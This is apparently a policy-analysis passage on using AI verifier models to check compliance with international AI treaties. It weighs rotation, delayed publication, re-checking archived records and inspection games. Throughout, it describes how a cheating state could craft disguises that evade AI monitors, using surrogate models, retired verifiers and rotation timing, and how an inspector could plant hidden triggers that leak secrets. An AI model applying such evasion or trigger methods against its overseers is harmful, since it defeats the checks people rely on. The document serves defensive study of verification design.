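Changing the key makes guessing take at most twice as long, because the attacker can no longer rule out guesses that have already failed. It does more to hinder an attacker who learns the key one part at a time, but only if the key changes often enough. In one example, an attacker could work out a four-part key in at most 1,024 probes. Changing the key every four probes made success far less likely, but when it changed only every 50 or 100 probes, the attacker's chance of success soon passed 90%.

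A treaty already blocks most attempts to learn the model's behavior gradually from its verdicts, because the host gets only 1,000 verdicts a year and risks a closer inspection with each fail. Rotation is more useful against theft. If spies need eight months to copy a model that stays in use for a year, the host can cheat reliably for the remaining four months. If the inspector replaces the model every six months, it is retired before the spies finish copying it.

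Rotation also works well when it makes the attacker's knowledge useless. In *MTD-Playground* (2026), frequent changes to the paths that data takes through a small test network left attackers with outdated paths and cut their success rate to between 4% and 20%. Rotating a verifier may help less, because a disguise that fooled the old verifier may still fool the new one.

### Weaknesses that outlive a model

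If a disguise that fooled the last verifier also fools the next one, A is zero, because the host has the disguise ready on the day the verifier changes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, measured how long altered photographs keep fooling an image model. They altered the photographs so that the model would give them one chosen label, then retested them as it learned new categories over nine more rounds of training. A standard attack worked about 21% of the time, averaged over all ten versions of the model. An attack designed to last averaged 50% on one image collection and 30% on another. This second attack used a public model that links pictures to words as a guide to what the chosen category generally looks like.

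Those averages include the original model, which the attacker had. On the nine updated versions alone, the durable attack averaged 35% and the six rival attacks about 7%. Updating broke most disguises, but many of those designed to survive updates still worked. A treaty host would also have an easier goal, since it needs only a pass. But these image models forgot much of what they had learned and averaged only about 60% accuracy, so they may have changed more between versions than a treaty verifier would.

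Gmail uses Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, to help send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes disguised a file's type 90% of the time without breaking the file. With Google's permission, they then removed the file extension from a malicious PDF and sent it through Gmail to an account of their own.

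They also tested the simplest form of rotation, retraining the same design from a different random start. This cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%. But when the attacker trained several substitute models and crafted each file to fool all of them, the attack became nearly as effective as one on the target. Retraining alone would delay a state only for as long as it takes to train those substitutes.

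Another defence worked much better. One round of the AES cipher scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, and the model learns to classify the scrambled version. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this defence into Gmail. The key is close to the small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's principle calls for, although changing it means training a new model. Nasr and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on harder tasks, and more rounds of scrambling made even Magika much less accurate. Scrambling would do more harm to a verifier that reads code, because a model built on an existing language model probably couldn't use scrambled text.

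Changing the kind of model may help more than retraining the same kind. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacked four defences that switch between models or replace them. Disguised malware that had fooled the attackers' own substitute models also got past a defence up to 96% of the time on Android and 42% on Windows. Two of the defences rarely changed models in practice, because one made new models only when it was idle and the other kept choosing the same one. A defence that mixed several kinds of model let through less than 1% of the disguised malware from one Android collection, but attackers who could query it repeatedly did much better.

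The timing of changes can also help an attacker. One of the defences replaced its models after a set number of queries, and Rashid and Such estimated that number by submitting the same file until the answer changed. They recommend a schedule that users can't influence. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) warns that in cloud computing, a fixed, observable cycle can reveal which configuration is active. A host that knew the date of the next change could hurry to use a working disguise before then, so the inspector would do better to replace verifiers on random dates.

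A host's skill at crafting disguises also carries over from one model to the next. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained a program to disguise Android malware by adding harmless pieces of other apps. When they moved from a substitute detector to a real target, reusing the program's learned strategy succeeded 82% more often, in relative terms, than reusing the disguised files. The program needs some answers from its target, however, and a treaty host could get these only through real submissions. They also found that ordinary updates to a hardened detector kept it accurate on new software but weakened its resistance to disguises, while updates that included crafted examples preserved both. An inspector would therefore have to harden each new generation of the verifier again.

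### Publishing each verifier after it retires

Delayed publication would work as follows.

1. The inspector trains a verifier and gives the host a commitment to its weights before using it.
2. The sealed machine proves that the weights it is running match the commitment. The host sees only the verdicts.
3. After an agreed term, the inspector retires the verifier and switches to a successor, having already given the host a commitment to that one too.
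4. The inspector hands over the retired weights, either at once or after a further delay.
5. The host recalculates the fingerprint to confirm that these are the weights the inspector committed to. It then runs its old submissions through the model and checks that it gets the same verdicts.
6. The host searches the model for hidden triggers.

Random opening shows the host only a sample of the models before use, while delayed publication eventually shows it every model that judged it. The host also has particular failures to explain, which makes the search easier. After job 417 failed, for example, the host could rerun the record with every job number from 1 to 1,000 and find that only 417 fails. It could then change the machine count to 512 and find that job 512 fails instead, a pattern that an ordinary mistake would be very unlikely to produce.

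The inspector can withdraw a false accusation that is discovered late, and pay compensation, but nobody can recover a leaked secret. If the inspector learned from the failure of job 417 how many machines the host has, finding the trigger a year later proves the theft without undoing it. Delayed publication therefore complements the limit on the verifier's output, which caps leaks but can't prevent a false accusation. Delayed publication is less useful if an accusation has already led to a closer inspection that exposed secrets, or been used as a pretext for a military strike.

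The prospect of publication should also deter an inspector from planting triggers. Cankaya assumes that treaty members want to hide any cheating, and that they won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. An inspector that planted a trigger would give the inspected state the evidence on a known date. Publication wouldn't deter an inspector that was confident its trigger was undetectable, or one that planned to leave the treaty before that date. To stop the inspector from refusing to publish, the two states could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several neutral states, which would release it on the agreed date.

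Rotation helps an inspector who wants to steal secrets, because a sealed verifier can answer only the questions its makers planned for, and each replacement lets them plan new ones. The host should limit false alarms per year, not per model. If it tolerates five from each model and the inspector replaces the verifier every three months, the maximum leak rises from 43 bits a year to about 132.

Retired models, like opened variants, give a cheating host something to practise on. Suppose again that one disguise in ten exploits a shared weakness and the rest have an even chance of working. The host then has a 55% chance of fooling the current verifier if it can practise on one retired model, and an 89% chance if it can practise on six.

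The inspector can counter this by starting each generation from a different base model with different training data. With secret fine-tuning, the host's audit of the published base reveals little unless the final verifier resembles that base. Delayed publication doesn't require generations to resemble each other, because the host eventually audits each model separately. The drawback is that the inspector needs a new base model for every generation, and even then the successors may share weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

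### Judging old evidence with new models

If the two states keep old submissions, they can also have later verifiers check them again. A cheating host then has to disguise its submissions well enough to fool models that don't exist yet, which it can't practise on.

Cankaya's 2026 proposal for verifying how states use AI computers is designed to allow this. The host keeps the evidence, and the inspector holds only signed hashes, the kind of fingerprint that commitments rely on.

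1. Simple devices on the network cables around the host's AI computers copy the traffic, calculate a hash for each batch of data and sign it.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The host recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the devices sent out nothing else.
3. The host stores the traffic, or a means of reproducing it exactly, along with a list of what each batch contains.
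4. At any later date, the inspector can pick hashes at random and challenge the host to produce the matching data.
5. The host feeds the data into the scheme's sealed computers, which check it against the hashes, repeat the calculations it describes and screen it for violations before they release a result.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host fails the challenge, so it can't rewrite an old record undetected after learning what a new verifier looks for. The network devices also leave the host less freedom to invent evidence, because the record has to match traffic that passed through the cables. Mixing a secret random number into the hash of any short or predictable record keeps the inspector from working out the contents by testing guesses against the hash.

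Cankaya argues that a cheater may be able to game any single way of screening records, but would find it harder to anticipate what future software will miss. Under the assumptions used for the retired models, a disguise has a 55% chance of fooling one new verifier but only a 13% chance of fooling five in a row. Weaknesses shared by the models keep this chance above 10%, but it could fall lower if a later generation no longer had them.

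The inspector would have to recheck more than a small sample. By Cankaya's figures, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation that appears in 1% of records. In the treaty with 1,000 submissions a year, a hidden training run might appear in only two. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of those two just 51% of the time, and the verifier would still have to recognise it. With so few submissions, the inspector could recheck them all.

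False alarms would then build up. After ten years, the archive would hold 10,000 submissions, and a new verifier that wrongly fails one compliant submission in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms when it rechecked them all. The inspector could require two verifiers of different designs to reject an old submission before counting it as failed. This would remove many false alarms, though fewer than if the two verifiers made mistakes independently. It would also let more disguises through.

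### Stored samples from the Olympic Games

Anti-doping officials already keep athletes' samples for years after the Olympic Games and retest some of them with newer methods. Retests led to about 65 doping cases from the 2008 Games in Beijing and just over 70 from the 2012 Games in London. Many of the athletes had used steroids and deliberately stopped early enough to pass the tests of the time. Laboratories later learned to detect breakdown products that stay in the body much longer, so the stored samples failed the newer tests.

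This is good evidence that re-judging can catch people who planned carefully around the methods they knew. It doesn't show what share of cheats re-judging catches, because officials chose which samples to retest partly by risk, and nobody knows how many drug users still passed. Dozens of athletes in London doped even though they could have known that officials stored samples, so the threat of a retest doesn't stop everyone.

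Re-judging would be harder under an AI treaty than in anti-doping. A host writes much of its own code and could aim for disguises that last, as the durable attack on image models did, whereas an athlete can't redesign the chemistry of a urine sample to suit a future test. The inspector in Cankaya's scheme would hold only hashes and would need the host's cooperation, while anti-doping authorities hold the samples themselves. Officials can take back a medal years later, but a state that secretly trained a powerful model would already have had years of use from it, so the penalty for late discovery would have to outweigh that gain.

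### What the host risks by keeping evidence

A host could reasonably object that it can't judge the risk of showing its records to models that don't exist yet. When the inspector seals a verifier before the host submits anything, the host can leave its most sensitive facts out of the records. Re-judging old records with a new verifier reverses that order, so the inspector could learn from other sources that a record contains something valuable, then train the new verifier to reveal it through a false alarm.

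A larger archive would raise the maximum amount of information that false alarms could leak, but better models alone would not. If the host tolerated ten false alarms among 10,000 old submissions, the choice of which ten to flag could leak up to 111 bits, and each further pass with a new model would raise that maximum. The host could insist on one fixed allowance of false alarms for all passes through the archive.

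The inspected state might also fear that later verifiers will apply stricter standards to work that was legal when it was done. The two states could guard against this by agreeing on a set of example records with the correct verdict for each, and requiring every new verifier to reproduce those verdicts before they run it on the archive. This test would catch an obvious change of standard but could miss a narrow one.

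The archive is a target for thieves. A state that would normally delete old logs and training data would have to keep them for years, in a form that its own computers can read. Cankaya's scheme reduces one part of this risk because confidential data never leaves the host's facility, even in encrypted form. An inspector therefore couldn't collect encrypted files now and decrypt them once codebreaking improves.

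Because the host holds the evidence, it can also leave the treaty and destroy the archive if relations collapse, leaving the inspector with hashes that reveal almost nothing. This makes the scheme safer for an honest host, but a cheating host could do the same if it expects the next verifier to expose it. The inspector would learn that the host was unwilling to be checked, but not whether it had something to hide.

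Letting the host delete each record after a fixed period, such as five years, would limit the risk on both sides. The host would know how long it must protect the data, and a cheating host would have to fool every verifier the inspector can build in that time. The right period depends on how long the secret stays sensitive. Program code may lose most of its value within a few years, while a warhead design can remain sensitive for decades.

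## When publication is the better choice: weighing leaks against missed violations

Held-back variants, secret fine-tuning and rotation all leave both states with some risk, so the states still have to decide how much of the verifier to publish. A simple model shows which facts that decision depends on. Its figures are assumptions unless a source is named.

### What each side needs

The host accepts a verifier if the harm it expects is smaller than what the treaty is worth to it:

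L + qA < V

Let L be the expected harm from leaks, q the chance of a false accusation, A the harm it would do, and V the treaty's value to the host. Suppose V is 100, L is 10 and A is 500. If the host thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspector will plant an accusation, its expected harm with a hidden verifier is 10 + 0.2 × 500 = 110, which is more than V, so it refuses the treaty. If the host gets the weights, and private dry runs cut that chance to 2%, the expected harm falls to 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 20 and it accepts. L stays the same because publishing the weights doesn't change the ceiling on leaks.

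The inspector is content if cheating doesn't pay. Let G be the host's gain from undetected cheating, P its loss if caught, and d the chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if (1 − d)G is less than dP, or

d > G / (G + P)

If the penalty is four times the gain, d must exceed 20%. In the earlier example, the host can fool a published verifier 95% of the time and a held-back variant 55% of the time, so the published verifier detects 5% of violations and the held-back one detects 45%.

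| Penalty if caught | Detection needed | Published verifier (5%) | Held-back variant (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of G | 67% | Cheating pays | Cheating pays |
| Equal to G | 50% | Cheating pays | Cheating pays |
| 4 times G | 20% | Cheating pays | Cheating doesn't pay |
| 30 times G | 3% | Cheating doesn't pay | Cheating doesn't pay |

Publication removes the deterrent when the penalty is between about 1.2 and 19 times the gain. Outside that range, publication doesn't affect whether the verifier deters the host.

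The 5% chance of detection is probably too high, because a host that tests its disguises in private can wait to cheat until one passes. Its risk of being caught is then close to zero, and no penalty would deter it. Publication may do little harm when the evidence is physical, because physical evidence is harder to fake. If publication raised the host's success rate only from 55% to 60%, the verifier would still detect 40% of violations.

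The inspector also has to consider that the host may refuse a hidden verifier. Suppose that without a treaty, there is a 60% chance each year that the host trains a forbidden model. With the hidden verifier, there is still a 2% chance that the host cheats, out of desperation or misjudgment, and a 1.1% chance of an undetected violation. With the published verifier, those chances are 20% and 19%. If the host would certainly accept the published verifier, publication is better once the chance that it would refuse the hidden one exceeds about 30%. But the inspector should treat a threat to refuse with caution, because a host that plans to cheat has even more reason to demand the weights than an honest one.

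### When penalties are weak

P is hard to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what response would follow a detected violation and what would make that response an effective deterrent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attacks. These would harm both sides, so a host may doubt that anyone would carry them out. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of a penalty worth 4G, the expected penalty is G and the required detection rate rises to 50%, which even the held-back variant doesn't reach.

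The only penalty for a violation may be the end of the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and a secret breakout that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. A country that its rival catches in time falls back into the race, so breaking out could gain it 0.7 or lose it 1.5. The formula then requires a detection rate of 32%, which the held-back variant reaches but the published verifier doesn't.

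The states can also lower the threshold by making cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can help stabilize an agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. If the gain from cheating halves while P stays at four times the original gain, the required detection rate falls from 20% to 11%.

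In a treaty with many members, one detection rate won't suit every state. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose administrators wanted a single technical standard for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A published verifier might be enough for a state with little to gain from cheating, but the treaty also has to deter the member most tempted to cheat.

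### When a missed violation is worse than no treaty

An inspector that trusts a false pass may hold back its own AI programme while the host moves ahead. In Gan's example, waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6, less than the 1.0 from an open race. Suppose an undetected violation under the treaty harms the inspector three times as much as a forbidden model trained in an open race. With the other figures unchanged, publication is then better only if the host is more than about 95% likely to refuse a hidden verifier, instead of 30%.

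If one missed violation would be disastrous, deterrence may be too low a standard. In Gan's example, a 32% detection rate is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. The two countries would pay for at most 1.7 times as much, enough to detect about 49% of breakouts, before the cost outweighed their gains from cooperating. In the treaty example, a 1.1% yearly chance of an undetected violation adds up to about 20% over 20 years, so an inspector facing a possible catastrophe shouldn't rely on the held-back variant alone either.

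Detection also has to come in time. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the later a country starts to cheat, the less time it needs to catch up with its halted rival. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months after two. Rechecking old records years later would be too late for the rival to respond.

How much risk to accept is a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. Two states that couldn't agree on a verifier might likewise settle for a narrower AI treaty that doesn't need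 one.

### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

The inspector can publish much without publishing the weights. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe how an inspector can lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The strategy can be random, so the host knows the odds of an inspection but not when one will happen.

The table shows why this can help. It uses a penalty of four times the gain and assumes that an inspection always finds a violation.

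| | Host complies | Host cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | Inspector −1, host 0 | Inspector −4, host −4 |
| Inspector doesn't look | Inspector 0, host 0 | Inspector −10, host +1 |

Without a commitment, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the host always complied, the inspector would have no reason to look, and the host would then cheat. In equilibrium, the inspector looks 20% of the time, the host cheats one time in seven, and the inspector loses about 1.4 per round on average.

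Now suppose the inspector commits in advance to looking slightly more than 20% of the time. The host does best by always complying, and the inspector's average loss falls to about 0.2. The inspector looks about as often as before, but the host can no longer hope to reduce inspections by behaving well.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, based this idea on the observation that the inspector can openly announce its plan, while a party that has promised to comply can't openly threaten to break its promise. Avenhaus and Krieger add that an announcement has no effect when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. But when false alarms are unavoidable, as they would be with an AI verifier, an announcement can lead a party to comply when it would otherwise cheat. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential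 Inspector-Leadership Games*, also found that telling the inspected party the procedures in advance leads it to comply under reasonable assumptions.

The host must not be able to see that the inspector has run out of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect. The host complies while any inspections remain, then cheats in every period left. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty for being caught equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with a 25% chance, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. If it inspects in the first period, the host can safely cheat in the other two. An inspector limited to 200 close inspections a year would have the same problem after the 200th. Giving every submission a fixed chance of close inspection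 avoids this.

For an AI verifier, the inspector could announce the number of sealed variants, the odds of drawing each one and what happens after a failed check, and keep only the result of the draw secret. Software makes this commitment more believable, because both states can read the program that makes the draw before they seal it. But the theory covers only how often to inspect. In von Stengel's game, every inspection catches a violation in progress. An AI verifier may not, because a disguise that fools all the variants will pass whichever one the machine draws.

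### When each state inspects the other

Some agreements require each state to prove its own compliance while checking everyone else's (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*). *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements and found that the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms.

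If two states use the same verifier on each other, the state that built it will have the weights when it submits its own evidence, and the other state will then demand them too. To keep the weights from whichever state is being inspected, each state would have to build its own verifier for judging the other, or a third party would have to build and keep a shared one. There is some precedent for using a third party in difficult cases. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections.

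Reciprocity can make a hidden verifier easier to accept. A state that plants a false accusation can expect one in return, which may make false accusations less likely. If q falls from 20% to 5%, the expected loss from a hidden verifier for the host in the example falls from 110 to 35, and the host accepts it. A state that demands the weights also has to hand over its own verifier's weights, which makes it easier for the other state to cheat.

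Evenly matched states may find it easiest to agree on the same rule for both, but they have less time to respond to a violation. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping the verifier's weights secret is then more valuable to each state when it inspects the other, even if each would prefer publication when it is inspected.

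### The verifier as one check among several

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for AI agreements: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If other checks already make cheating unprofitable, publishing the verifier does much less damage. With a penalty of 4G, a published verifier that detects 5% of violations is enough to make cheating unprofitable if the other checks independently catch about 16%.

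Those checks have to cover the same kind of violation. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the host's records are accurate, confirming that the recorded work follows the rules, looking for unrecorded work in known data centres, and looking for hidden data centres. An AI verifier that reads training records mainly does the second task. Power meters and network taps can help show that a record is genuine, but they can't show whether the training method in it is forbidden. Baker and colleagues suggest backup tests on separate chips, perhaps with different test data, but if another AI model runs those tests, it may share the verifier's weaknesses.

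The more independent checks on a record's content therefore depend on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%, just above the 16% needed. If only 20 people know, the chance is 4%. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well reporting programmes work, and warn that automation may reduce the number of people who could report a violation.

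They also point out that a cheating state will cheat where the inspector is weakest. Suppose the inspector would find a hidden data centre only 15% of the time. Keeping the weights secret might raise the verifier's detection rate from 5% to 45%, but the state would then build a hidden data centre instead, and its risk of being caught would rise only from 5% to 15%. With a penalty of 4G, cheating would still be worthwhile. Until the inspector gets better at finding hidden data centres, secrecy will help it less than the rise in the verifier's detection rate suggests.

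### A second look by people

If people review every "fail" result before anyone makes an accusation, a verifier with unpublished weights becomes less dangerous for the host. Suppose review cuts the harm of a planted accusation from 500 to 200. Even with a 20% chance of a planted accusation, the host's expected loss falls from 110 to 50, and it accepts the treaty without seeing the weights.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps. The inspector first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious activity more closely. If that doesn't settle the matter, the states could let people examine the records, starting with the host's own relevant employees and bringing in the inspector's staff only if necessary. This order also limits what a planted fail could expose.

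A second look also lets the inspector use a stricter verifier, since each false alarm does less harm. The host might tolerate 20 false alarms a year instead of five, although that would raise the upper bound on leaks from 43 bits to 138.

But reviewing only the fails can't catch a crafted submission, because the verifier has passed it. People would also have to examine a random sample of passes. If a hidden training run appears in two of the 1,000 yearly submissions and people always recognise it, they would have to check about 80 passes a year to make up for a published verifier's low detection rate. A host willing to let foreign experts read 80 of its most sensitive records a year would have much less need for an AI verifier. Having the host's own employees review the passes would expose less, but they may be loyal to the state they are checking.

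### The case for full publication

A penalty often depends on whether other states believe the accusation. If the verifier is secret, the host can claim that the inspector rigged it. Publishing the weights lets neutral experts study the model and rerun a disputed submission on secure equipment.

Suppose that joint sanctions would cost the host 8G, and that other checks catch 10% of violations. If other states believe a secret verifier's accusations only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 0.8G, and deterring the host requires a detection rate of 56%. The held-back variant and the other checks together reach only about 50%, so they don't deter it. If other states believe a public verifier's accusations nine times in ten, the required rate falls to 12%. The published verifier and the other checks together reach about 14%, which is enough to deter the host.

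The best argument against publication is that it lets the host test privately, which cuts the verifier's 5% detection rate to almost nothing and leaves only the 10% from the other checks, which is too little. The inspector can also make its accusations credible without publishing the weights in advance. It could give the host a commitment to the weights at the start, then reveal them to neutral states if the host disputes a fail.

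### The case for full secrecy

The limit on leaks protects the host's secrets even if the host never sees the verifier. Baker and colleagues warn that showing the host the tests could make it easier to "cheat the tests", and Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. If people also review every fail result, the host has some protection against false accusations, and the inspector keeps the higher detection rate.

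The best reply is that deterrence depends on the detection rate the host believes in, and secrecy makes the true rate hard to show. If the verifier catches 45% of violations but the host thinks it catches 10%, the host will cheat when the penalty is 4G, and 55% of its attempts will succeed. The inspector could ask neutral experts to test the sealed verifier with crafted violations and announce how many the verifier caught. That would show the host that cheating is risky, but it wouldn't prove that the verifier has no trigger for false accusations. The inspector could also let the host's experts examine the weights under supervision without taking a copy. A host that still fears a planted trigger may refuse to sign, leaving the inspector with no verifier.
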